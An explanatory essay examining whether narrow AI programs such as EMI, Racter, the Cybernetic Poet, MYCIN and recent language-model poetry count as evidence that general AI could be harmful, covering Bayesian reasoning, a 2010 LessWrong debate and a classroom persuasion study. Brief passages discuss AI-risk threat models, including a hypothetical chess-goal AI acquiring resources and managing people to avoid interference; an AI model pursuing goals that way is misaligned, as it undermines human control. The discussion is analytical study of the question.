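# Whether narrow AI that composes music, writes poetry or diagnoses illness shows that general AI could be harmful

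## The argument and the terms it uses

Narrow AI is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Such programs have composed music, written verse and diagnosed disease, and some people take this as evidence that general AI could be harmful. In its everyday form, their argument is roughly that writing a sonata or recognising an infection from its symptoms used to take a trained human mind, and machines now do both, so machines can think. They conclude that somebody will eventually build a machine that can think about anything, and that it could hurt people badly.

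The first half of this argument, which moves from narrow skill to general ability, is an old idea. People have also used it in reverse, to argue that computers will never have the narrow skill because they can't have the general ability. In 1989, after winning a two-game match against a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He thought that was impossible, so he presumably also thought that no computer could beat the champion. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 but could do nothing else on his list.

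Kasparov assumed that anyone who masters one hard task can master the others. The everyday argument relies on a similar, though perhaps weaker, assumption, and adds claims about goals and safeguards that are unrelated to chess or sonatas. These claims have to be separated before anyone can judge them.

### Terms

General AI means a system that can learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can, without anyone having to rebuild it for each one. Much of the literature calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The condition about rebuilding matters a good deal. A laboratory that owns a composing program, a verse program and a diagnosis program owns three narrow systems, and if it puts all three in one box it has a box with three skills. The box still can't learn to negotiate a lease. (Skill here means only how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do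 so. A program that stores the right answer to every question in an exam has perfect skill at that exam.)

General-purpose models, which are single trained models that perform many kinds of task, fit awkwardly into this division. The most familiar example is the large language model, which is trained on huge quantities of text and generates text. The same model can write a sonnet and discuss a patient's symptoms without being rebuilt, so it clearly isn't narrow in the way Deep Blue was. People disagree about whether it counts as general AI. The answer depends on how many tasks "most" covers, how well the system has to do them, and how much it must be able to learn on the job, as a new employee does.

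The last term is general deductive power, which is the ability to work out, in any subject, what follows from the facts and which actions would reach a goal. Logicians use "deductive" more strictly, for conclusions that the premises guarantee. Here it also covers ordinary planning, such as working out that to open a locked door you must get the key from the caretaker, who goes home at six. A person of average intelligence has general deductive power in this sense, despite often being wrong. The argument doesn't require the power to solve any problem, though careless writers tend to stretch the phrase to mean that. There is no agreed account of the mechanism that would give a machine this ability.

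### Four premises

Spelled out, the everyday argument has four premises.

1. Machines do tasks that people once thought needed human intelligence.
2. This is evidence that somebody can build a system with general deductive power.
3. A system with that power and a goal could work out harmful means to the goal.
4. Nothing reliably prevents the system from using those means.

The conclusion is that general AI could do harm.

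Premise 1 is about people's expectations as well as machines. If most experts in 1950 thought that only a human mind could write a passable chorale, and a program then wrote one, machines may have more intelligence than the experts expected, or writing a chorale may take less intelligence than they thought. Premise 2 requires the first explanation to be true to a fair degree, but the chorale alone doesn't settle which explanation is right.

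In this version of the argument, music, verse and diagnosis bear only on premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 and 4 concern what a system with general deductive power could do if one existed, so someone who regards general AI as a fantasy can accept them. Showing that a composing program is just a collection of tricks therefore removes one support for the conclusion, but does not show that general AI would be safe. There may be other grounds for thinking general AI possible. The human brain, for instance, is a physical object that reasons about all sorts of subjects, and this would be true even if no program had ever composed music.

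The words "and a goal" in premise 3 matter because a system that can work out how to poison a reservoir may not be disposed to do it, and a definition of general AI that mentions only learning and reasoning leaves that disposition open. The word "reliably" in premise 4 matters too. If safeguards sometimes fail, that is enough to conclude that general AI could do harm. Concluding that it probably will do harm requires showing that safeguards fail often, or that a single failure is likely and would be very harmful.

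The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors, writing after the release of ChatGPT, analyse a similar argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. This version is simpler, and it usefully requires anyone who expects humanity to survive to say which premise is false. But its first premise is a prediction given without a reason, whereas the everyday argument cites what programs can already do. Its second premise is also far stronger than premises 3 and 4 together, because it replaces "could work out harmful means" with "will destroy humanity". An argument for the modest conclusion doesn't need either prediction.

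### Three strengths and three conclusions

People who say that narrow AI "implies" something about general AI may mean that narrow AI proves it, is evidence for it, or shows that it is possible.

Proof is the most demanding standard. If skill at one task proved general ability, every system with the skill would have the ability, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. Deep Blue is a counterexample for chess, because it competed at championship level but could not write a play. This counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that if machines master chess, they are somewhat more likely to go on to master other things.

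That weaker claim is about evidence, and evidence has an exact meaning in probability theory. An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H when E is more likely if H is true than if H is false. The size of the effect comes from Bayes's rule, in the form

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that engineers can build general deductive power within some period. She then hears of a program that composes convincing chorales. If she thinks such a program is 1.5 times as likely to exist if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, she multiplies her odds by 1.5, which raises her estimate to about 27%. If she thinks engineers would have produced the program either way, because chorales follow rules that a programmer can write down, her estimate stays at 20%. Two people can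 therefore agree about how good the chorales are and still reasonably disagree about whether the program is evidence about general AI.

Showing that something is possible doesn't show that it is likely. One winning lottery ticket shows that a ticket can win, but it gives the holder of another ticket no reason to expect money. A program that composes music shows that a machine can compose. If composing requires general deductive power, the program also shows that a machine can have that power. If it doesn't, the program is at most evidence for that possibility, to be weighed using Bayes's rule.

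The conclusion also varies independently. It may be that general AI could do harm, that it probably will, or that it will soon. A ladder could kill the person on it, but nearly everyone who climbs one comes down unharmed, so support for the claim that general AI could do harm is not support for the claim that it probably will. Support for the claim that it probably will is also not support for the claim that it will soon. A major earthquake on an active fault may be close to certain over a thousand years, but a householder learns very little from that about next year.

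"Soon" is also ambiguous, since it can mean soon from now or soon after somebody builds general AI. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a conclusion near the far end of this scale, about human survival and general AI that can do scientific and engineering work. Its author thinks the catastrophe could plausibly come within three months or a year of the technology's invention. Somebody could accept that while believing that the invention itself is a century away. The weaker claim that general AI could do harm doesn't require a timetable at all. The post's argument also needs five premises, the first of which is that it is substantially difficult to avert instrumental pressures, meaning the way many different goals push towards the same intermediate steps, such as getting hold of resources.

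Finally, "harm" can mean anything from one wrong prescription to the death of everyone. Accepting that a general AI could do harm on the scale of one wrong prescription concedes very little, since much simpler software can do that too.

### A dispute on LessWrong in 2010

In a long LessWrong thread titled *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, people used narrow programs to argue about general AI. A list attached to an earlier post there, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, dates the thread to 1 November 2010. The SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation that warned of the dangers of general AI. The thread was about what the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had called the institute's "Scary Idea": that anyone who moves towards advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very likely bring about the end of the human race.

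XiXiDu, the pseudonymous user who opened the thread, doubted that this was likely, though he accepted that there was a considerable risk. He argued that a research team would have to succeed at every hard part of building a self-improving intelligence and then fail at the one part that limits how far it goes. He thought most projects would fail earlier and less dramatically.

One of his opponents replied that simple brute force already outdoes people in narrow domains, and cited Deep Blue, evolutionary algorithms for antenna design (which improve a design by repeated variation and selection) and the composing program Emily Howell. Another participant objected to grouping Emily Howell with the others. The defenders of these examples took a general AI for granted. They argued that human programmers can write an "idiot savant" program for any problem that is specified well enough, so a general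 AI with a human programmer's ability could do the same, and might do years of that work in minutes. They did not argue that the existence of such programs shows general AI to be feasible. Their argument therefore supports premise 3, because it concerns what a general AI could do with its abilities once it had them, but it does not support premise 2.

Other participants used narrow systems to make different points. When XiXiDu suggested that a machine would do only what somebody had told it to do, one participant replied that chess programs already plan, and play moves that nobody told them to play. Another cited a neural network whose trainers supposedly wanted it to spot camouflaged tanks, but which had learned to recognise the time of day the photographs were taken. This was meant to show that programmers routinely fail to get what they intend, which bears on premise 4. XiXiDu used chess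 to argue the other way. He said that any given chess program is much more likely to lose to a human player than to win, and that ordinary research is unlikely to produce a program that plays superhuman chess and also breaks out of its limits. None of these examples was used to infer general ability from narrow skill.

The distinctions above would have helped with two confusions in the exchange. The first was about the conclusion, since XiXiDu and a critic spent some time arguing about different claims. XiXiDu was attacking the claim that general AI would *likely* consume humanity. The critic replied that the actual claim was that people *run the risk* of accidentally making something that does bad things to humanity, which requires neither self-improvement nor extinction. The critic added that this was the default outcome unless somebody took extraordinary precautions, which is closer to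 "likely".

The other confusion was over what "general AI" meant. By a general intelligence XiXiDu meant one that can learn whatever a human being can learn and make use of it, and he observed that this definition does not include an urge to improve itself without limit or an objection to being switched off. His critics had in mind a system that acts in the world to pursue goals. He wrote that he could not disagree about the danger under their definition, and he admitted that his own had been considerably weaker. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether having a goal should be part of the definition of general AI or a separate premise. It should be a separate premise, because including it in the definition lets a person assume the most contestable part of the argument without defending it.

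### Anders's classroom study

In spring 2011, Geoff Anders tested an argument of this kind on his two undergraduate classes, as reported in *AGI threat persuasion study* (2011). He gave each class three sessions intended to move the students as far as he could towards believing that general AI would soon cause human extinction, and he said openly that he used both rational and non-rational methods. The students completed a survey before and after the sessions, and their answers shifted by a statistically significant amount towards expecting general AI to have a larger and worse impact.

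A statistically significant shift is one that chance alone would seldom produce, but it isn't necessarily large. Anders was trying to persuade students that extinction would come soon, which is about as strong a conclusion as anyone can draw in this field. A student who came to expect a larger and worse impact had moved toward that conclusion but might still have been far from believing it.

His strategy was to get the students to come up with the ideas themselves. In one exercise he asked them to imagine a general AI whose only goal was to become the best possible chess player, and to suggest how it might do this. He then found fault with their plans. He pointed out that a thunderstorm could cut the power and stop the AI from improving. When the students added a backup generator, he asked what would happen if people did not want to install one, and told them that they had exchanged a power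 problem for a "human compliance problem". A student who keeps answering such objections will soon describe an AI that manages people in order to get better at chess. This is a good exercise in premise 3. Even some readers who disliked the rest of the study admired his habit of asking how the AI would do what a student had just proposed.

He also showed a video of Big Dog, a four-legged walking robot, and wrote that he had picked "freaky" material wherever possible while taking care never to remark on its freakiness. He played two clips from the film *Terminator 2*, one because it showed a war between humans and robots and the other because it had the most ominous dialogue he could find. Before any of this, he had told the classes a couple of times that the AI arguments were "awesome" or "epic". According to one critic, he also led the students through claims that a computer can never play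 some game, following each with the news that a computer now plays it. If that description is fair, the lesson included the step from narrow skill to general ability, with games as the examples instead of music or medicine.

The critic was commenting on *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a LessWrong post about the study that received a mixed response. One reader found an error in the data tables. Anders corrected it and reported that some figures changed but his final conclusions did not. The more serious complaint was that the study had no control group. One commenter wrote that a competent teacher who believes in a threat and has a captive audience could, on average, raise undergraduates' fear of any threat they already had in mind. The commenter wanted comparison classes, and the suggested topics were an alien invasion and the biblical end times. Anders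 thought the "before" surveys made a class with no AI lesson unnecessary, but he called teaching about another threat an interesting idea. He also said he had been testing a method of persuasion, not how students would respond to an unbiased presentation of the evidence.

That last point is a fair defence of the study, but it also means that nobody can use the study to support the argument. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Neither property depends on who hears the argument or how they react. By Bayes's rule, the shift in the surveys could still be indirect evidence of soundness, but only if a sound argument was more likely to produce it than an unsound one. With three sessions, ominous film clips, an enthusiastic teacher and nobody to argue the other side, a shift was likely either way. A class on alien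 invasion would have tested this. If those students had shifted as far towards fearing aliens, the shift in the AI classes would not have supported the argument about AI.

The students' failure to refute Anders also adds little support to his argument. He had taught them that if they looked for flaws in an argument and could not find any, they should consider that it might have none. That is reasonable advice for someone with ample time and sources, but these students had three class sessions. The critic noted that Anders set no homework and gave them no time outside class to think of counter-arguments.

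None of this counts against the conclusion either. A teacher can use *Terminator 2* to persuade people of something true.

Later measurements of persuasion have the same limit, even where the design is better. *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, asked readers to read one of several essays explaining AI risk, including one by the blogger himself, and then answer questions about it. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* he reported no firm winner. His own essay was rather uncommon among readers whose concern had jumped by three points or more, and another essay was unusually bad at holding its gains over the following month, but he warned that he might be reading too much into noise. Even if the differences were real, they would show only that some essays were more persuasive than others. All the essays were about the same danger, and the results do not measure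 how great it is.

An expert finding an argument about the risk from general AI convincing does not by itself show that the argument is sound, because people who know the field well hold very different beliefs about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that started from this disagreement and asked AI experts how convincing they found various threat models, which are accounts of how general AI might lead to catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that a person gives to such a catastrophe.)

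## How early programs composed music, wrote verse and diagnosed illness

Premise 1 of the everyday argument is about machines that compose music, write verse and diagnose disease. A convincing chorale or a correct prescription looks the same whether the machine worked it out by reasoning or copied most of it from people, so judging the premise requires looking at how the programs worked. The best-known early programs are simple enough to explain.

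### Music from a database of scores

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, turned to software because he could no longer write music. According to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, he felt that he had lost all ability to make aesthetic judgments, and he hoped to build a virtual David Cope that would compose in his style. He told the Computer History Museum that he meant the program to provoke him. When it produced something, he would think "I wouldn't do that!" and go off and write what he would do. On Radiolab (2010), he said he had decided to build "not so much a composing engine, but an analytical engine".

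The program was called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, and people often call it Emmy. *From Experiments in Music Intelligence (Emmy) to Emily Howell* (Selfridge-Field, 2016) lists its main steps. Somebody first encodes scores as numbers that give the pitch and timing of each note. The program then analyses the encoded works, stores what it finds and uses it to generate new works.

The generating step is easiest to follow with Bach's chorales, which are four-part hymns. The program cuts each chorale into fragments, which can be as short as one beat. With each fragment it stores the notes the four voices moved to next. To compose, it takes one fragment, looks up those next notes, and searches the database for a different fragment that begins on them. It joins the two and repeats. Because Bach wrote every move from one set of notes to the next, the joins mostly follow the rules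 of good part-writing, although nobody programmed those rules in.

A forerunner of this method is the eighteenth-century musical dice game, in which players rolled dice to choose the next bar from a set that a composer had written. The composer had to make sure in advance that the bars would fit together. EMI was a real advance because it could work out from the scores which fragments would fit.

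Cope added two refinements. The first was to look for signatures, which are short patterns that recur in several works by the same composer. The program kept these whole when it cut up everything else, so a listener who knew Mozart would still hear some of his habits. The second was to label passages by their function. The labels were statement, preparation, extension, antecedent and consequent (S, P, E, A and C), where an antecedent sets up an expectation and a consequent answers it. A small grammar then governed which labels could replace which. One rule allows S to become A followed by C, another allows A to become P followed by A, and a third allows C to become P followed by C. Starting from a single S, these three rules give

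S → A C → P A C → P A P C.

The program now has a plan for a phrase that prepares, raises an expectation, prepares again and answers. It fills each position with a fragment that has the right label. The program could assign the labels through its own analysis, or a person could assign them by hand, and Cope seems to have tried both.

The labels were useful because plain recombination accounts only for the next join, not the whole piece. According to *Early Cope*, a web page on Cope's methods, the results could be quite good locally but often lacked higher-level structure.

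The best-known listening test of EMI took place at the University of Oregon in 1997. The pianist Winifred Kerner played an audience three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach himself, one by EMI, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. According to press accounts, the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's, which hurt Larson.

This was an impressive result for the program but a weak experiment. With only three pieces, an audience that chose at random would pick EMI's as the Bach one time in three. Adding listeners does not help much, since they all heard the same performance of the same three pieces and could be misled by the same feature of one of them. Cope also controlled what the public heard of EMI's work. *David Cope and Emily* (2010), a reposted newspaper interview, reports that he limited its output to 11,000 chosen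 pieces before he unplugged it. Passing for Bach in a short piece is also a much smaller achievement than Bach's, because EMI needed a database of his music to do it.

Cope then worked on a successor, Emily Howell, whose database covers 36 composers from Palestrina to Cope himself. He enters a phrase and the program responds with music of its own. The finished pieces are far more collaborative than EMI's, so it is harder to say how much of each is due to the program.

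In a 2010 LessWrong thread, one participant objected to grouping Emily Howell with Deep Blue and evolved antennas. The objector pointed out that Deep Blue had beaten the world champion and that the evolved antenna was better than its human-designed competitors, then asked what "sufficiently-specified compositional problem" Emily Howell had solved better than people. Someone suggested the problem of making the music that its co-composer, Cope, wanted. The objector replied that showing this would require one or more people to sit down with Cope, try to write the music he wanted, and fail. Cope's own work couldn't serve as the failed attempt, because he had also written music by hand and presumably didn't consider it a failure.

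A defender of the comparison conceded that EMI would have been a better example, because "write a piece in the style of Beethoven" is at least a specification. The objector thought EMI's imitations of Beethoven were no better than what a typical human composer would write given the same request, but agreed that computers beat people in many narrow domains.

The objector was right about Emily Howell, because claiming that a machine does a task better than people requires a way to compare them, and nobody had supplied one. But premise 1 requires only that machines do the task, and matching a typical human composer is enough for that. The Oregon vote is therefore more relevant to the premise than the question of who is better.

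### Verse from templates and from word sequences

In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* as the work of Racter, a computer program created by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter. The cover copy quotes Racter's programmer as saying that the program, once running, "needs no input from the outside world". According to the introduction, a computer wrote everything else in the book, and the text was proofread for spelling but otherwise "completely unedited".

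The results are odd and sometimes charming. The New Criterion quotes a passage in which the narrator says of electricity, "I need it more than I need lamb or pork or lettuce or cucumber."

Racter used templates, which are sentences with gaps and instructions about which list of words may fill each gap. Something like "I need it more than I need [food] or [food]" would give the line about lamb and lettuce if the program also had a list of foods. Racter's programming language, INRAC, could handle lists of related words and had a built-in system for conjugating verbs, so the output was grammatical. But most of the joke is in the comparison of electricity with food, and whoever wrote the template had already chosen that comparison.

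Henrickson (2021), in *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard*, investigated who had really produced the book and corresponded with its creators. One reviewer she cites concluded that the version of INRAC sold to the public could not have produced the book. He thought Racter had worked from deliberately wacky templates in "a style that's really Chamberlain's". The public version was closer to Mad Libs, the party game in which players choose words for the blanks in a story before they see it.

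People had also selected the book's contents from a much larger quantity of output. The claim that the text was unedited could be true of each sentence and still mislead readers about the book, because selecting the best pages is much of an editor's work. The program chose the words and put the sentences together, using word lists and templates that people had written.

In November 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the engineer John Keklak received a patent for Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet. The program read a collection of poems, built what Kurzweil Technologies calls a word-sequence model, and used it to write new stanzas. Kurzweil wanted to avoid templates. *The Muse Is in the Software* (The New York Times, 2003) quotes Kurzweil as saying that other poetry programs took "fixed, fill-in-the-blank approaches".

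A very simple model of this kind counts which words follow which. Suppose that in one poet's work the words "down the" come before "river" twice and before "page" once. After writing "down the", the program writes "river" two times in three and "page" one time in three, then looks up what tends to follow that word. Kurzweil's program also added rhymes and rhythms, according to Herman (2003) in *Eye Opener*. A user could blend several authors or set up what ELMCIP's *Ray Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet* calls "poet personalities", each with its own model and settings.

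After reading poems by Wendy Dennis, whom Kurzweil employed as a poet, the program wrote one stanza that goes "Sashay down the page / through the lioness / nestled in my soul." This is better than most people would expect from a program that counts words. But readers of poetry are also used to interpreting odd images, so they will try to work out what the lioness stands for rather than assume it is a misprint.

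In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil printed 28 stanzas, some by his poetry program and some by the poets whose work it had processed, and invited readers to mark each one C for computer or H for human. A reader who guesses will get about 14 right. Kurzweil called this a domain-specific Turing test. In the full Turing test, a judge interviews a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. The poetry version has no interview, so the judge can't ask why a stanza mentions a lioness. It tests whether a few lines could pass as a poet's, and a program can produce such lines without any representation of what they mean.

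Human poems, rather than templates, largely explain the Cybernetic Poet's output, because the program took its vocabulary and many of its word sequences from those poems. People may also select from that output, since Kurzweil regarded the program as an aid for poets who lacked inspiration, and a poet who uses it that way keeps the good lines and throws out the rest.

### Diagnosis from rules

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, meaning a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. The first version had about 200 rules. A typical one, as Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives it, runs roughly as follows:

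IF the organism's identity is not yet known for certain, and it is gram-negative (according to a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic,
THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae.

MYCIN used its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the goal and working back to the facts it needs. The goal was to decide on therapy, and the first condition was that the patient had an organism that needed treatment. The program searched for rules that could settle this and found one covering organisms associated with significant disease. It then had to determine whether this organism was significant. Five rules could help, and one of them applied if the sample had come from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where the sample had come from, so the program asked the doctor.

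The program then passed the answer back up the chain of rules. If the answer ruled out a rule's first condition, the program dropped that rule without asking about the other conditions. It asked the doctor for laboratory results straight away but tried to deduce most other things before asking about them. A consultation could therefore look like an interview with someone who knew what to ask next. The doctor could type WHY after a question, and the program would use the chain of rules to explain why it had asked.

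Most of the rules were uncertain, so each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Where a rule had several conditions, the program took the certainty of the weakest and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If the weakest condition had a certainty of 0.75 and the rule had a factor of 0.8, the conclusion received 0.6. When a second rule supported the same conclusion, the program combined the two positive factors X and Y by the formula

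X + Y × (1 − X).

Two supporting rules with values of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and 1, which represents certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never go above 1.

Conflicting evidence was harder to handle. The original method totalled the support for a conclusion and subtracted the total opposition. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's own book, describes how a single opposing rule could cancel the support of many others. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but one opposing rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, and the program usually ignored anything at or below 0.2. From about 1977, the program divided the sum of two opposing factors by 1 minus the smaller of their sizes. In the same case, this gives 0.199/0.2, or just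 over 0.99. Adding an opposing factor of −0.4 to the 0.76 above gives (0.76 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.6, so the opposing factor exactly cancels the earlier rule of 0.4.

MYCIN's certainty factors are not probabilities. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition was inconsistent with the formulas that combined them. The combined value also rises quickly as rules are added. Ten rules with a factor of 0.1 each combine to about 0.65, which is too high if all ten are based on the same symptom.

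These faults mattered surprisingly little. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper, who worked on MYCIN, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. Even when every factor was rounded to a size of 0, 0.5 or 1, the recommended treatment stayed the same in seven of the ten cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. This is partly because one drug can work against many organisms. But the experiment also indicates that MYCIN's competence came mostly from the content of its rules, which infectious disease specialists had supplied.

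### How good MYCIN's advice was

Two early evaluations asked experts to judge MYCIN's advice on blood infections, and both found about 75% approval. The developers were disappointed because they had wanted at least 90%. But the judges knew they were assessing a computer, and some held that against it. One commented that the program lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the third evaluation, in which the raters did not know that any of the prescriptions came from a program. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every case from the same written summary. The people could use textbooks and take as long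 as they liked. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists rated all of them, in random order and a standard format. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where a majority of the judges (five or more of the eight) accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
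|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The program beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it prescribed better. The difference across the whole group was statistically significant, but that group includes a student with 24. In the third column the program only ties with the doctors who had treated the patients, though those doctors had often prescribed more drugs than necessary. Yu and colleagues concluded only that MYCIN compared favourably with the Stanford specialists, and named the small number of cases as their main limitation.

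MYCIN's score of 65% is better than it sounds, because the experts often disagreed with one another. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis of the same data, which found that two judges would differ about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. The analysis also scored the judges' own recommendations. They averaged about 70%, and half the judges scored above all ten of the original prescribers. So MYCIN was about as good as a Stanford specialist on these cases, and the best outside experts were probably better.

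The study tested how well the program chose antibiotics when the organism had not yet been identified. That choice involves some diagnosis, but the study did not test examining a patient or deciding what to record, because people had done both before the program started.

MYCIN never entered routine use, mainly for reasons other than the quality of its advice. Its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, this could take half an hour or more. The program was so big that running it on its own computer would have been too expensive. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money for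 extending its knowledge was hard to find. The developers had also become more interested in building new systems that fixed flaws in its design. Active research on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

### What happened when the task changed

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example of MYCIN's limits in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If a doctor told it that the patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course ended. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

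The program had no means of detecting the problem. McCarthy's list of the kinds of thing it could hold information about included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but not illness or death. If a user entered a bacterium that doctors came to understand only after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response". It gave the same reply if the user entered that the patient was dead. It also never compared patients, so modifying it to learn from its cases would have been hard.

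Extending the program even to a related task took a lot of human work. The 1975 version dealt with blood infections. By the time the program could also advise on meningitis, it had about 500 rules, and most of the 300 or so new ones were about meningitis. A medical student moving from one infection to the other would also have to learn new things, but could do so without someone writing out every rule.

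The music and verse programs coped better with a change of style. EMI could imitate a different composer if given that composer's scores, and the Cybernetic Poet could do the same with a different poet. Racter was less flexible, because a new style required new templates. But the programs could not adapt to requests about anything other than style. A composer can write a piece for a particular funeral, with a quiet passage where the coffin comes in. A poet can write about a neighbour's divorce and leave out the parts that would hurt her. The recombination method and the word-sequence model could not follow such instructions, because neither contained any information about funerals or neighbours.

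Cope (1999), in *Facing the Music*, complained that listeners redefined their terms to avoid evaluating what EMI had produced. He had a point. Someone who says before the concert that only a human mind can write good Bach, and says afterwards that the program wasn't really composing, has changed the test. Premise 1 holds if the task is to produce a short piece that an audience takes for Bach, or to choose an antibiotic from a written case summary. Machines did both decades ago, and some people had thought these tasks would take a human mind.

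But those people were partly right, because a great deal of human intelligence had gone into the results earlier, through Bach's chorales, Chamberlain's templates and the specialists' rules. Premise 1 is true of the finished product but much less true of the work that led to it. Of the four programs, MYCIN gives the premise the most support, since it could draw a chain of conclusions about a patient whom none of its rule-writers had seen. This is deduction in a plain sense, within one small part of medicine.

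## The same three tasks in 2025 and 2026

Racter and MYCIN each did one task. People who cite machine poetry or diagnosis today are mostly citing general-purpose models, so "narrow AI" no longer describes those two examples very well. The term still fits music, because the best-known generators of recorded songs do nothing else.

How well these systems do the tasks is a separate matter, and the answer depends a good deal on who is judging.

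### Verse and literary prose

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known reader test of AI poetry in 2024. They gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by famous poets such as Shakespeare and T.S. Eliot and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in those poets' styles. According to a press release from the publisher, Nature Asia (*人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*), readers tended to take the AI poems for human work, and the five poems they thought least likely to be human were all by real poets. Another 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Those told nothing about the authors preferred the AI poems, while those told that an AI wrote the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever the actual author was.

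*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), criticizes the poems. He and the readers may not disagree by much, since banal poems are usually easy to follow, and Porter and Machery suggested that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. They also suggested that people mistook the difficulty of the human-written poems for machine incoherence.

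Specialised programs could also more or less fool readers years before 2025. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, including a 2015 test of rule-based programs such as Racter in which about 65% of readers couldn't identify the author, though the test lacked experimental control. It also cites Deep-speare, a 2018 model built for poetry, whose readers guessed right 53% of the time. Models that weren't built for poetry can now fool readers too.

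In their own experiment, Marklová and colleagues cut Czech poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 for another stanza and used its answer unedited. They then showed 126 Czech speakers a mixture of the model's stanzas and the poets' own. The readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time overall, and only 40.2% of the time for contemporary poems. People who couldn't tell the difference would be right about half the time, so with the contemporary poems these readers probably noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it. That difference may have been clarity, since on a scale from 0 to 4 they gave the model's contemporary stanzas 2.5 for making sense and the poets' 1.6. The method may have helped the model here, because a poet's stanza can depend heavily on earlier lines, which the readers did not see.

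*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes seven months of coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew verse. In each session the researchers introduced a principle of poetry, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model summarised the principle for use in later sessions. They did not retrain the model, so everything it gained from the coaching was text it could consult. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged a selection of its poems alongside poems by established poets. They labelled the model's poems human 52% of the time and the poets' 54%. Each figure is based on only 150 judgements, and the results are consistent with a true gap of up to about 18 percentage points.

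GPT-4 never learned to keep up strict rhyme and metre. Tohar and colleagues suspected that a system that predicts the next word lacks the planning that rhyme requires. The Czech results count against this as a general explanation, because readers rated the rhymes in GPT-4.5's nonsense verse about as highly as those of the human poets.

Small panels of better-read judges have also struggled. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with more than ten years' schooling in classical Chinese literature each judged 600 poems, and they did worse than software that examines how probable the wording is. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) reports that 16 people who knew English poetry recognised about 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. It concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance with human poets", but a guessing test can't establish that,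 because software can often find differences that readers miss.

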